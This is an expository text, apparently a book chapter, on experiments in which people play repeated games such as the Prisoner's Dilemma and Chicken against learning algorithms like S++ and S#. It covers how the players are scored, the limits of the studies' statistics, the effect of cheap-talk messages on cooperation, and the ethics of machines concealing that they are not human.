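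Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who interact with machines should decide whether the machines may hide what they are, since anything else would violate those people's autonomy and dignity. But a machine cannot ask for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine, so people would have to agree in advance on a policy that allows deception in certain situations.

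As a precedent, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues mention orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, so that the jury judges the playing and not the player's gender. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because blind auditions are fairer to musicians as well as more efficient, whereas nobody owes fairness to a machine, and hiding one may be disrespectful to the people who deal with it. Another difference is that the jury knows about the screen, so it is more like the participants in 2014, who knew that they lacked information, than someone who believes a false label.

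The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, commenting on the study in Nature Middle East (2019), favoured a right to know in most situations, and at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He added that contact with another person can have benefits that are hard to measure and easy to lose when pursuing efficiency. A cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not measure these benefits, so the ten-point drop in cooperation under disclosure is not enough on its own to decide whether people should be told.

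## Scoring the players and reading the first comparison

Researchers score repeated games by the cooperation rate, a player's own payoff, the pair's joint payoff, the payoff in late rounds, or payoffs standardised across games. A player can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For the first comparison of S++ with people, two papers that appear to report the same sessions emphasise different scores and leave very different impressions of how well S++ did.

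### How the scores disagree in Chicken

Own payoff, a player's average payoff per round, is the most direct score because each player aims to collect as many points as possible. Joint payoff is the average of the two players' own payoffs. The rate of mutual cooperation is the share of rounds in which the pair plays the Nash bargaining solution. Oudah and colleagues also measure partner cooperation, the share of rounds in which the partner chooses the action best for the player, given the player's own action.

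The next table applies these scores to four ways of playing fifty rounds of Chicken.

| | Own payoff | Joint payoff | Own payoff, last ten rounds | Mutual cooperation | Partner cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always swerve** | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 100% | 100% |
| **Player always drives on, partner always swerves** | 1.00 | 0.665 | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
| **Players take turns driving on** | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0% | 50% |
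| **Both drive on for 20 rounds, then both swerve** | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.84 | 60% | 60% |

The player that scores best on its own payoff is one that never cooperates while its partner always does. It earns 1.00 per round, the maximum possible, but the pair never reaches mutual cooperation and averages 0.665 when 0.84 was available. Own payoff may be enough for someone who wants a program to earn money for its owner, but testing whether people and machines can find good compromises requires the joint payoff or the rate of mutual cooperation.

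A player's own payoff also depends heavily on the choice of partners. A player who always drives on earns 1.00 with a partner who gives in at once and nothing with one who never does. If all partners are one of these two kinds, the player averages more than 0.84 only if more than 84 per cent of them give in at once.

Joint payoff is a poor guide to fairness in some games. In Shapley's game, it depends only on how often the players avoid a tie, so a pair scores 0.50 whether the same player always wins or the two take turns winning.

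The rate of mutual cooperation does not measure what happens in the other rounds. Suppose a pair cooperates in 30 per cent of rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players defect in the rest, each averages 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.32. If they take turns exploiting each other, each averages 0.53.

For this reason, Crandall and colleagues use the rate to support the payoffs rather than replace them. In the last of their three experiments with people, the two scores correlated at 0.909, so differences in cooperation accounted for about 83 per cent of the variation in payoffs. The correlation may be weaker among people alone, because the 66 participants played only three games each, and many of the 574 results presumably came from programs that cooperated with copies of themselves.

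### Late rounds, standardised payoffs and the wish to play again

If a learner does badly at first and well later, an average over the whole game hides the improvement. In *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner*, Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues (2015) were particularly interested in payoffs in later rounds, because these indicate how well an algorithm has learned to play with people.

But a late score leaves out what players lose while they are learning. In the table, the players who crash for 20 rounds earn more in the last ten rounds than the players who take turns, but less over the whole game. They would catch up only after 96 rounds. A late score is therefore a better guide to how a long relationship would go, and the full average is a better guide to how well a player does in a short one.

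Payoffs from different games are hard to average, because 0.60 is the reward for full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but a mediocre result in Chicken. Crandall and colleagues therefore standardised them. This usually means subtracting the game's average payoff from a player's payoff and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely payoffs vary. Suppose payoffs average 0.60 in Chicken with a standard deviation of 0.12, and 0.35 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a standard deviation of 0.15. Then 0.66 in Chicken becomes +0.5, and 0.50 in the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes +1.0.

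A standardised payoff depends on who else took part. If a researcher adds a weak algorithm, everyone else's score goes up. The average is also always zero, whether the players all did well or all did badly, so a reader cannot tell from these scores how close anyone came to a good compromise.

Oudah and colleagues argued in 2018 that any score based on payoffs is incomplete, because outside the laboratory people can often choose whether to deal with someone again. They asked participants whether they would like to play with the same partner again and, at the end, which of their four partners they liked best. A partner got one point if the participant wanted to play with them again and one for being liked best, so the score ran from 0 to 2. In the 2014 sessions, nobody could stop playing with a bully, and a player who annoyed its partner suffered for it only if the partner retaliated in the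 game.

### What the 2014 study found

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues scored the players by their average payoffs. For each kind of partner, they compared the scores of people, S++ and the model-based learner.

| Partner | Result over the four games |
|---|---|
| **People** | S++ and people did about equally well; the model-based learner did worse |
| **S++** | S++ did best, then people, then the model-based learner |
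| **Model-based learner** | S++ tended to do better than people, and both did better than the model-based learner |

In self-play, S++ earned more than people overall, and people earned more than the model-based learner. S++'s payoffs rose over the rounds in all four games, while people's did not rise consistently. S++ did not lead in Chicken, because the two copies spent the early rounds trying to bully each other. Their average payoffs eventually matched or passed people's, so scoring only the late rounds would have favored S++ more than the full average did.

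The results for Chicken also imply that people earned less against S++ than against another person. Two copies of S++ earned no more in this game than two people did, and people earned less against S++ than S++ earned against its copy, as in the other three games. We would expect this if S++ bullied people as it bullied its copy, and people gave in more often or took longer to settle than the copy did.

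Two of the comparisons overlap, because games between two copies of S++ count both as self-play and as results against S++. S++'s success in both therefore comes partly from the same games. Only the first row's comparison involves human partners throughout, and in it S++ and people did equally well.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues report standard errors but no significance tests. A standard error is the standard deviation of a set of results divided by the square root of their number, and estimates how far the average may be off by chance. Two averages with the same standard error must differ by about 2.8 standard errors to pass a test at the usual 5 per cent level, and by slightly more when the groups are small. Readers who treat any visible gap between the error bars as a real difference will be wrong fairly often.

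Testing every gap between the three players, with three kinds of partner and four games, would mean 36 comparisons. Even if all the players were equally good, about two would pass a 5 per cent test by chance. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence for S++ than any single gap, especially against copies of S++, where S++ came out ahead in all four games.

In the game Chaos, the two roles are not equally good. If both players choose their equilibrium action, the row player gets 0.46 and the column player 0.67. People played the column role against the programs, but the published payoffs of S++ and the model-based learner are for the row role. Comparing how people and S++ each did against S++ in Chaos therefore appears to mean comparing column payoffs with row payoffs.

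The bias could favor either people or S++. At the equilibrium, people would score 0.21 more than S++ without having played any better. Another outcome, which pays the row player 1.00 and the column player nothing, would have the opposite effect. The results against human partners are less vulnerable to this bias because all the payoffs in them come from the row role.

### A second account of the same sessions

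In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall and colleagues describe an initial experiment that is almost certainly the 2014 study. It matches that study in its partners, number of games and length, and all five researchers who wrote the 2014 paper also co-wrote the later one. The numbers of participants fit too. The later paper's three experiments involved 220 people. The last had 66, and Oudah and colleagues had 96 in their 2015 work with the same block-sharing game, which leaves 58 for the first.

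The second account sounds much less favourable. When S++ was paired with a person, the two played the Nash bargaining solution in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Crandall and colleagues conclude that S++ does not consistently form cooperative relationships with people, and that none of their 25 algorithms works well with both people and other algorithms.

But people did not cooperate consistently with each other either. In the preprint, Crandall and colleagues report that S++ cooperated with people as often as people cooperated with each other in the same studies. According to the 2014 paper, people often failed to reach compromises that would have benefited both players.

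The two papers therefore agree on the facts but apply different standards. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compared S++ with the human baseline, which it met. Crandall and colleagues compared it with the best compromise available, and both S++ and people fell far short. The human baseline suited the first paper's argument that machines had caught up with people in social games. The second paper's argument required a shortcoming that messages between the players might remedy, and the stricter standard revealed one.

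The second account makes the first result less impressive, because matching people means less if people do poorly themselves. In these sessions they could not talk, did not know who their partner was and met that partner only once. A human baseline also needs an absolute score beside it, because a reader who saw only that S++ did as well as people could easily assume that partners cooperated most of the time.

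In the last experiment by Crandall and colleagues, which used Chicken, the Alternator Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who could not communicate again did not cooperate often, whether a person was paired with another person or with S++.

### How much 58 people can show

With only about 14 games per algorithm and seven between people for each payoff table, the 2014 study could reveal only large differences. A standard approximation for the smallest difference that a test at the 5 per cent level will detect four times out of five is

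2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations,

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5 per cent level, and 0.84, for the 80 per cent chance of detection.

| Comparison | Group sizes | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| S++ and the model-based learner, one game | 14 and 14 | 1.06 standard deviations |
| S++ and people, one game | 14 and 7 | 1.30 standard deviations |
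| S++ and people, all four games | 58 and 29 | 0.64 standard deviations |

These figures are slightly too optimistic for the smallest groups. If payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma vary between games with a standard deviation of 0.15, the second row corresponds to a difference of almost 0.20 per round, half the gap between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Many researchers would want to know about a true difference of half a standard deviation, but a comparison of two groups of 14 would have only about a one in four chance of detecting it.

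Combining the four games helps, as the last row shows. But the same 58 people played in both groups, so an unusually generous or stubborn player influences both averages. A proper analysis has to allow for that.

#### Why fifty rounds are not fifty observations

Fourteen games of fifty rounds produce 700 rounds, but these carry less information than 700 independent observations would, because rounds in the same game affect one another. If one player follows Grim and the other defects in round 5, that defection largely determines the next 45 rounds. A pair that has cooperated for 20 rounds will probably cooperate in the next one, so that round adds little information about how other pairs would play.

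Statisticians describe this dependence by a correlation ρ between rounds of the same game. With m rounds per game, the effective number of independent observations is the total number of rounds divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.5, the divisor for fifty rounds is 25.5, and the 700 rounds are equivalent to about 27 independent observations. If ρ is 0.9, they are equivalent to about 16, hardly more than the number of games. Treating all 700 rounds as independent when ρ is 0.5 would make the standard error about five times too small, and trivial differences would look significant.

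The safest unit of analysis is the game, with one score for each. When two people play each other, the pair gets one score, because both players' payoffs result from the same sequence of moves. Longer games make each pair's score more precise, but estimating how much pairs differ requires more pairs.

#### Why finding no difference does not show equality

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that S++ and people did about equally well with human partners. Even if their averages in the Prisoner's Dilemma had been the same, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between them would extend about 0.15 in either direction, given 14 games for S++, seven for people and a standard deviation of 0.15. S++ could therefore be much better or much worse than people.

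To show that two players are about equal, a researcher has to decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole plausible range of the difference lies within that limit. Mutzner and colleagues did this when they concluded that the AI label changed contributions by less than 5 tokens. In the example above, a limit of 0.05 per round would require roughly 150 games in each group.

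The same problem appears in current work. Anwar and Georgalos found joint cooperation of 81.2 per cent when people could chat with GPT-5.2 once before a game and 83.2 per cent when they could chat repeatedly. They call these levels similar, citing a p-value of 0.699. That value means only that a gap of two percentage points could easily arise by chance. If it comes from an ordinary test of the difference, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about 8 points in favour of the single chat to 12 points in favour of repeated chat.

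Their broader conclusion, that the single chat provides most of the benefit, is better supported. Cooperation was 45.3 per cent without any chat, and one chat raised it by about 36 points. Repeated chat could plausibly add at most a third of that.

#### When an average describes hardly anyone

In their first 2015 experiment, Oudah and colleagues had 48 people play a maze version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players had to cross the maze in opposite directions through one of several gates. If both used Gate B, each got 16 points. If both tried the shorter route through Gate A, each got 7. A player who got through Gate A alone got 22, and the other player got nothing.

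Twelve people played with a version of S++ designed for games with several moves per round. Another twelve played with CFR, a regret-minimising method that had succeeded in poker, and the remaining 24 played each other. In the last few rounds, S++, CFR and people all averaged about 10 points with human partners. Oudah and colleagues found no clear and substantial difference between them.

They also recorded how each game stood at the end of fifty rounds. Half a game in the table means a pair was split between two outcomes.

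| Player facing a person | Both cooperate (16 each) | Both defect (7 each) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Another person** | 3 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| **S++** | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| **CFR** | 0 | 11 | 1 |

An average of 10 describes almost none of these games, since most pairs had settled on 16 or on 7. The averages also hide the fact that S++ reached cooperation with five people and CFR with none. That difference is statistically significant by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts (p = 0.04). The difference between S++ and people, five games against three, could easily be chance (p = 0.67).

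S++'s additional cooperation may have raised its average so little because S++ kept offering to cooperate, by going to Gate B, every few rounds when its partner was defecting, and it earned nothing each time the offer was rejected. CFR did not make such offers, and it could earn 22 whenever a person tried to cooperate.

### Playing a copy and playing a stranger

S++ had its clearest advantage over people in self-play. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues consider self-play important because a strategy that spreads through a population will increasingly play against copies of itself. If two companies used S++ to deal with each other, the self-play score would be the relevant one, and S++ would probably serve them better than two human negotiators who could not talk.

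Self-play is a less equal contest for judging whether S++ plays as well as a person. Two copies of S++ compute the same possible compromises before the first round and lower their aspiration levels by the same rule. They still have to settle on one of the compromises, but each is looking for what the other can offer. Two people in the laboratory are strangers who may differ in their sense of fairness, their patience and their understanding of the payoff table. When researchers call both situations self-play, they are comparing an algorithm paired with a copy of itself to a person paired with a different person.

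Strategies with the same high self-play score can also score very differently against other partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, always cooperating, tit for tat and Grim all earn 0.60 per round against a copy of themselves. Against a partner who always defects, tit for tat and Grim average 0.196 per round over fifty rounds, and always cooperating earns nothing. A program could even open with a secret sequence of moves, cooperate with any partner who makes the same moves, and defect against everyone else. It would score almost perfectly in self-play but cooperate with a person only if that person happened to play the same sequence.

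A learner can also score low in self-play and still do well with other players. For example, the model-based learner ends up defecting against a copy of itself but can learn to cooperate with tit for tat.

The same algorithm can cooperate much better with copies of itself than with people. In 25 simulated maze games between copies, S++ quickly reached a very high level of cooperation. With people, it reached that level in five of twelve games. In the block-sharing game, two copies needed about 30 rounds to reach a high level, and S++ rarely reached the best compromise with people. Oudah and colleagues interpreted the gap as a sign that S++ could cooperate but could not make its intentions clear to a person through its moves alone.

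## Letting the players send messages

Suppose S++ offers mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and its partner defects once. S++ defects for a round or two as punishment and then cooperates again. The partner sees only the moves, which could mean that a punishment has ended, that the program is trying moves at random, or that it is luring the partner into cooperating so that it can defect. A partner who suspects a lure will probably defect again, and S++ then starts another punishment.

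A player that can explain its moves can avoid this misunderstanding. Crandall and colleagues suspected that S++ often fails to cooperate with people because it cannot send or respond to such signals, so they extended it into S# (pronounced "S sharp"), which can do both. Its messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending them does not directly affect either player's payoff and they bind nobody. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate is weak evidence of cooperation, because a player who plans to defect would make the same promise. In a repeated game, the partner can compare each promise with the move that follows, so a player who keeps its word can gradually earn trust.

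### How S# explains its strategy

Most learning algorithms have no plan that a message could describe. Knowing Sarsa's estimated values, for example, would hardly help a partner decide what to do. S++ follows one expert at a time, and most of its experts have a plan you could state in one sentence, such as cooperating and punishing any defection.

S# gives each expert a state machine, which is a list of situations with rules for moving between them and a message for each move. The table shows part of the one for a trigger strategy that offers an equal deal. The messages come from an early version that Oudah and colleagues tested in 2015.

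| Event | Message | What the algorithm does next |
|---|---|---|
| It selects this expert | An offer to cooperate and a threat to punish defection | Cooperates |
| The round's payoff is satisfactory | "Excellent!" | Keeps cooperating |
| The partner profits from defecting | "You will pay for this!" | Starts the punishment |
| The punishment lowers the partner's payoff | "Take that!" | Continues the punishment |
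| The partner has lost what it gained | "I forgive you." | Cooperates again |

After its partner defects, the algorithm names the action it expected, so the partner knows what to change. It praises the partner in the first five satisfactory rounds and then rarely sends messages while cooperation lasts. When it switches to another expert, it sends a message such as "I've changed my mind", because an unexplained switch would look irrational.

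The events in the table can occur in any game, so the designers do not have to write new messages for each game. In a game with a simple payoff table, S# can propose exact actions. When each round consists of many moves, it uses general phrases such as "Let's cooperate" and leaves the partner to work out the details.

S# usually keeps its word because its messages describe what it is about to do. But a partner can exploit an honest player who announces its plans. S# therefore sends fewer messages to a partner who repeatedly ignores its proposals, which also imitates how people show displeasure through silence. In the version Oudah and colleagues described in 2018, the probability of sending a message falls by ten percentage points with each ignored proposal, down to 10 per cent after nine.

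### How S# uses a partner's proposals

Like S++, S# chooses only among experts that could meet its aspiration level, α. If the partner has proposed a solution, S# further limits the choice to experts whose plans also fit the proposal.

Suppose α is 0.55 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A trigger strategy that offers mutual cooperation, worth 0.60, and one that demands a lopsided deal, worth 0.80, both qualify. S++ might spend several rounds on the lopsided deal before giving it up. If the partner proposes mutual cooperation, S# can rule out the lopsided deal at once.

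If α is 0.70, no expert that aims at mutual cooperation qualifies, and S# chooses the same way S++ does. A proposal can therefore speed up an agreement that S# would already accept, but it cannot make S# accept a lower payoff.

A dishonest partner could exploit this rule by proposing mutual cooperation in every round and then defecting. Once α is 0.60 or less, S# would keep accepting the proposal, because its poor payoffs would lower α further and mutual cooperation would still qualify. To guard against this, Crandall and colleagues made S# consider a partner's proposals less often the more often the partner breaks them.

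### The maze and the block game

In 2015, Oudah and colleagues tested whether messages help in two games with several moves per round. One was the maze version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players who fully cooperate both use Gate B and get 16 points each. The other was a block game in which two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. A set is valid if the blocks all have the same colour, all have the same shape, or have neither colour nor shape in common. A valid set earns the sum of the numbers on its blocks, and an invalid one loses a quarter of that sum.

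The players can reach several compromises:

| Arrangement | Payoffs in a round | Average if players take turns |
|---|---|---|
| One takes the squares, the other the triangles | 40 and 10 | 25 |
| One takes the red blocks, the other the blue | 23 and 17 | 20 |
| Both take mixed sets | 18 and 18 | 18 |

Taking turns with the squares earns the most points but requires trust. A player can secure 18 points with a mixed set, so accepting the triangles means giving up 8 points in the hope of getting 40 in the next round.

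The first group of 48 people played 54 rounds of the maze and 51 of the block game without communicating, and did not know whether their partner was a person, S++ or CFR. A second group of 48 played the same games with communication. Half of them played each other and could talk freely. The other half faced a small humanoid robot that spoke for S++. With twelve of these people, the robot only commented on past play, such as with praise or complaints. With the other twelve, it also announced plans, including offers, threats and changes of strategy. The robot did not respond to anything people said.

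The next table shows how many of twelve games had reached the best compromise after fifty rounds, counting a split pair as half.

| Player facing a person | Maze: both use Gate B | Block game: turns with the squares |
|---|---|---|
| **Person, silent** | 3 | 2 |
| **Person, talking freely** | 12 | 7 |
| **CFR, silent** | 0 | 0 |
| **S++, silent** | 5 | 1.5 |
| **S++, comments only** | 5.5 | 3.5 |
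| **S++, comments and plans** | 9.5 | 9 |

Over the last ten rounds of both games, S++ earned significantly more with comments and plans than in silence (p = 0.003), but not with comments alone (p = 0.23). The counts in the table are less conclusive for the maze, where the rise from 5 to 9.5 could be chance (Fisher's exact test, p between 0.09 and 0.21, depending on whether 9.5 is rounded up or down). The rise from 1.5 to 9 in the block game is unlikely to be chance (p about 0.01 or less by the same test).

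Talking did not always produce a fair deal. In two of the twelve block games between people who could talk, one player ended up always taking the squares, which had not happened between silent players. This also happened in two games with the robot that announced plans.

Besides communicating, people in the second group could see whether their partner was a person or a robot, and a robot in the room may hold a player's attention better than a screen. But the robot that only commented was just as visible and achieved little more than the silent program, so the plans are the more likely cause of the improvement. People also rated the robot as more intelligent when it announced plans, but not when it only commented.

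#### Why the silent version failed

A later experiment with the block game suggests that people's difficulty in reading S++ was only part of the problem. In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) first had 20 pairs of people play 15 rounds each. Ten pairs played silently, and none of them took turns with the squares in consecutive rounds. Most settled for safer deals, such as mixed sets. But two silent copies of S# often learned to take turns with the squares and almost never settled for less.

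S# starts with a high aspiration level, so it does not consider the safe deals until riskier ones have failed. People playing silently prefer the safe deals from the start. When 45 people played with a robot arm controlled by S#, the pairs cooperated in only about a quarter of rounds if the robot gave no signals, and more than twice as often if it announced its strategy. Facial expressions and remarks about feelings also helped without any announcement of strategy, unlike the comments in 2015, but each version of the robot played with only about eleven people.

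To find out whether people were simply reacting to a robot, Whiting and colleagues had ten more people play in silence with a human assistant who secretly picked the blocks S# chose. The results closely resembled those with the silent robot, so the main obstacle seems to have been S#'s strategy rather than the robot's appearance. Messages can persuade a person to try the riskier deal, but an algorithm willing to begin with a safe one might not need to persuade people as much.

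The robot used its messages to promote unfair deals as well as fair ones. In 12 of the 22 games in which it announced its strategy, it proposed at least once that it should always get the squares. People made the equivalent proposal in only four of these games.

### Broken promises in the 66-person study

Crandall and colleagues tested the full version of S#, which also responds to proposals, with 66 people in Chicken, the Alternator Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants played each other and S# through a screen that hid the partner's identity. In some games, both players could send messages before each round, and neither saw the other's message until both had sent theirs. People had to choose from the same 19 kinds of message as S#.

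Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#, and helped pairs start cooperating sooner. S# sent more hateful and threatening messages than people did, while people sent more praise. Even so, Crandall and colleagues found no significant difference in how participants rated S# and human partners for intelligence, clarity of intentions or useful communication, or in how often participants thought each was human.

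Two copies of S# cooperated about as often without messages as two people did with them. With messages, the S# pairs cooperated far more consistently than people did. Many people defected after cooperation was under way, which usually left them worse off, and a sizeable share broke some of their promises. S# rarely did either, and Crandall and colleagues attribute people's lower cooperation to these two habits.

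They then estimated how often people would have cooperated if they had been as loyal and honest as S# but had otherwise behaved the same. Here, a loyal player keeps cooperating once both players have established cooperation, and an honest player carries out the plans it has agreed to.

A single defection can greatly reduce how often a pair cooperates. Suppose that two people cooperate in rounds 10 and 11, one defects in round 12, and they never cooperate again. They have cooperated in two of fifty rounds, or 4 per cent. If both had been loyal, they would also have cooperated in the remaining 39 rounds, bringing the rate to 82 per cent. Honesty matters more at the start, because a pair that agrees to cooperate and keeps the agreement can begin at once. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had been both loyal and honest, pairs of them would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs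 of S#.

The estimate shows how much cooperation was lost after promises and established cooperation broke down. It is not a forecast because, like regret, it holds the rest of the players' behaviour fixed. People who knew that their partner always kept its word might have made different proposals or trusted it sooner, so the true gain could have been larger. The estimate also does not explain why people defected. Some may have been greedy, and others bored, mistaken or afraid that their partner was about to defect first.

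### Which messages help, and with which learner

Oudah and colleagues returned to the subject in 2018 with two experiments that separated an algorithm's moves from its messages. In the first, 96 people played with S# or EEE#. EEE# uses the same experts as S# but usually follows the one with the best estimated payoff, as EEE does. It also handles proposals differently. If the partner makes a proposal that fits an expert, EEE# estimates that expert's value as

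w × (payoff promised by the proposal) + (1 − w) × (payoff estimated from experience),

where w = 1/(1 + k/9) and k is the number of rounds in which it has followed that expert. At first w is 1, so EEE# takes the promise at face value. After nine rounds w is 0.5. If mutual cooperation promises 0.60 but the expert has averaged only 0.20, its estimated value is then 0.40. EEE# thus gradually discounts a partner who breaks its promises.

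Each algorithm played in four styles. The polite style followed the advice in Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. In the factual style, the algorithm stated its plans without emotion, and in the insulting style, it belittled its partner. In the silent style, it took the partner's proposals into account but sent no messages. After a defection, for example, a partner might read "understandable, but it won't help u" in the polite style and "u r so untrustworthy" in the insulting one.

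Even when the messages were insulting, people cooperated more than they did with silent algorithms, and the algorithms earned more. However, people thought less of the character of a partner who insulted them. The polite and factual styles did about equally well on every measure, so avoiding insults seems to have mattered more than being friendly.

#### Retaliation needs an explanation

After being exploited by a partner, the algorithm S# defected immediately in 76 per cent of cases, while EEE# did so in only 27 per cent.

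A calculation for the Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this matters. A person who defects on a cooperating program gains 0.40 in that round. If the program retaliates with probability x in the next round while the person cooperates, the person loses 0.60 with that probability. The expected gain over the two rounds is

0.40 − 0.60x,

which is positive when x is below two-thirds. The percentages are averages over all four games, but if they applied here, exploiting EEE# once would gain 0.24 points, while exploiting S# would lose 0.06. People had good reason to cooperate with S# and less reason to cooperate with EEE#. Over all styles, S# earned more than EEE#, and its human partners earned less.

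Without messages, people cooperated more with EEE# than with S#, the reverse of the result with messages. They rated silent S# as less trustworthy and more of a bully than silent EEE#. Silent S# also ended up most often in outcomes that were bad for both players. Its firmness thus worked much better when people knew why it was punishing them and how to make it stop.

In the second experiment, 48 people played with the full, polite S# and with three versions that could neither announce plans nor understand proposals. One of the three was polite, one was insulting and one was silent. The full S# won more cooperation and earned more than each of the others. Of the three limited versions, the polite one did no better than the silent one on any of the four main measures.

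This experiment removed both abilities at once, so it cannot show whether announcing plans or understanding proposals mattered more. The other results suggest that announcing plans did. In 2015, the robot did well while ignoring what people said, but the silent S# of 2018 did poorly even though it took people's proposals into account.

### Scoring what partners think

Whether partners want to play again can greatly affect a program's total earnings. If a partner returns after each game with probability r, the expected number of games is 1/(1−r). A program that averages 0.60 per round and keeps half its partners after each game plays an average of two games with each. One that averages 0.55 and keeps four-fifths of them plays five, and earns more than twice as much from each partner in total. Partners may also recommend a program to others or warn them against it.

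Besides asking participants whether they wanted to play again, Oudah and colleagues had them rate each partner from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including trustworthiness, forgiveness and selfishness. The character score is the average of the eight ratings, after reversing those for the three bad qualities.

The results support measuring people's opinions separately from earnings. The polite and insulting versions of S# earned similar amounts, but people rated the polite one's character higher. People also earned more with EEE# than with S#, yet they were not significantly more eager to play with EEE# again.

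Opinions are harder to interpret than payoffs, however. Participants' saying they would play again does not affect their earnings, so it is itself a kind of cheap talk. A stricter test would let them choose their partner for another paid game. A program might also win good ratings by letting its partners exploit it, so its own earnings still matter. Oudah and colleagues score opinions and influence over the partner separately, which makes this trade-off visible but does not settle how many points a better reputation is worth.

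### Whether messages improved the learning

S# is identical to S++ when nobody can send messages, so messages may have made the game easier without improving the learning algorithm. The results for people support this objection. In the 66-person study, pairs of people gained as much from messages as pairs of a person and S# did, and in the maze they gained more. These gains don't show that the people had become better learners.

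The objection holds for comparisons between silent and talking players. If a silent S++ cooperates in one game and a talking S# cooperates twice as often in another, the difference does not measure learning from the partner's moves. The designers also wrote the messages and fixed their meanings in advance. In the 66-person study, people could send only these messages, so S# did not have to understand ordinary language.

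Messages make the game easier for both people and the algorithm, so comparing them is still fair when both have the same messages. S# matched people under these conditions, as S++ had without messages. Messages therefore changed the algorithm's performance relative to people much less than they changed the amount of cooperation.

The easier game also cannot explain why S# and EEE# changed places. Both used the same experts and sent the same kinds of message, but S# benefited more from messages. How an algorithm chooses its strategies therefore still matters when it can send messages. S# also has to learn whether its partner's proposals are reliable. This is a narrower achievement than learning to cooperate from moves alone, which S# still often failed to do with people in 2020.

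## Experiments that use learning algorithms to study how people play

Crandall and his colleagues built S++ and S# to play well, but experimental economists have had people play against learning algorithms to find out how people learn. When two people play each other, both keep adapting, so a researcher cannot tell from the record of their moves whose adjustment caused which change. If a program with a known learning rule takes one side, the researcher knows how that side responds to every move and can measure the person's response separately.

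In the simplest experiment of this kind, *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), people played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with robots that they knew followed Grim, so they had nothing to learn about their partner. The best response can be calculated and depends on the continuation probability. People cooperated in the first round more often than this calculation predicts, although they did so more when the game was more likely to continue. Some also cooperated after defecting, which is pointless with Grim, and people who scored higher on a measure of cognition made this mistake less often. People can therefore do poorly in a repeated game without misjudging their partner.

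### Two games and two models of learning

Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, used algorithms that economists had proposed as models of human learning. They chose two games in which the only equilibrium of a single round has both players choosing at random. One of them, Pursue-Evade, is zero-sum.

| | Partner plays Left | Partner plays Right |
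|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Left** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player plays Right** | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

In equilibrium, both players choose Left two-thirds of the time, and the row player gets an average payoff of 0.67. In the second game, Gamble-Safe, each player can take a guaranteed payoff of 1 or gamble on getting 2 or nothing.

| | Partner gambles | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player gambles** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
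| **Player plays safe** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the equilibrium of Gamble-Safe, the player and the partner each gamble half the time and average 1, the same as they would get by always playing safe. Both do better if the partner always gambles and the player gambles in every fourth round, which gives the partner an average of 1.50 and the player 1.25. The game therefore leaves room for cooperation, unlike Pursue-Evade, which is pure conflict.

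Both algorithms keep a score for each action and choose actions with higher scores more often. The first is a reinforcement learner designed by the economists Ido Erev and Alvin Roth. After each round it updates both scores:

new score = (1−φ) × old score + w × (payoff − lowest payoff in the game).

The payoff for the action not played is what it would have earned against the partner's move. The weight w is 1 − ε/2 for the action played and ε/2 for the other. The parameter φ sets how fast old experience fades. The probability of each action is its share of the total score.

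The second algorithm, experience-weighted attraction, also keeps a measure of experience, N, which makes each new round count for less as it grows:

new N = ρN + 1

new score = (φ × N × old score + w × payoff) / new N.

Here φ is the share of the old score that the learner keeps, and ρ is the share of old experience that it keeps. The probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power λ × score, so a larger λ makes the learner favour the higher-scoring action more strongly. Depending on its settings, the rule can act as a simple reinforcement learner or as fictitious play with some randomness in its choices.

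Under both rules, play tends to change slowly. Suppose the reinforcement learner's scores are 20 for Left and 10 for Right, and φ and ε are zero. If it plays Right and wins 2 points, the score for Right rises to 12, and the probability of playing Right rises only from 33 to 37.5 per cent.

Shachat and Swarthout set the algorithms' parameters to fit the play of 20 pairs of people in Pursue-Evade and 15 pairs in Gamble-Safe. They then recruited new pairs, who played each other for 23 rounds. For the rest of the session, each person played against an algorithm without being told. The algorithms had been updating their scores since the first round, and they held back each move until both people had chosen, so that the pace of the game would not reveal the switch. Sixty people played Pursue-Evade, half against each algorithm, and 24 played Gamble-Safe against the reinforcement learner.

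Experience-weighted attraction is missing from the Gamble-Safe results because the fitting method failed. In two of the 15 human pairs, one player ended up always playing safe while the other always gambled, which gave them 1 and 2 points. Under the model, such a long run of identical choices has a probability close to zero.

### Noticing an opportunity and profiting from it

The algorithms adapted to their partners' habits better than people did. In Gamble-Safe, the more often a person in the column role gambled, the more often the reinforcement learner did too (a correlation of 0.93), which is the right way for the row player to adjust. Significant correlations of this kind appeared in four of the six combinations of game, role and algorithm, while pairs of people showed none in either game.

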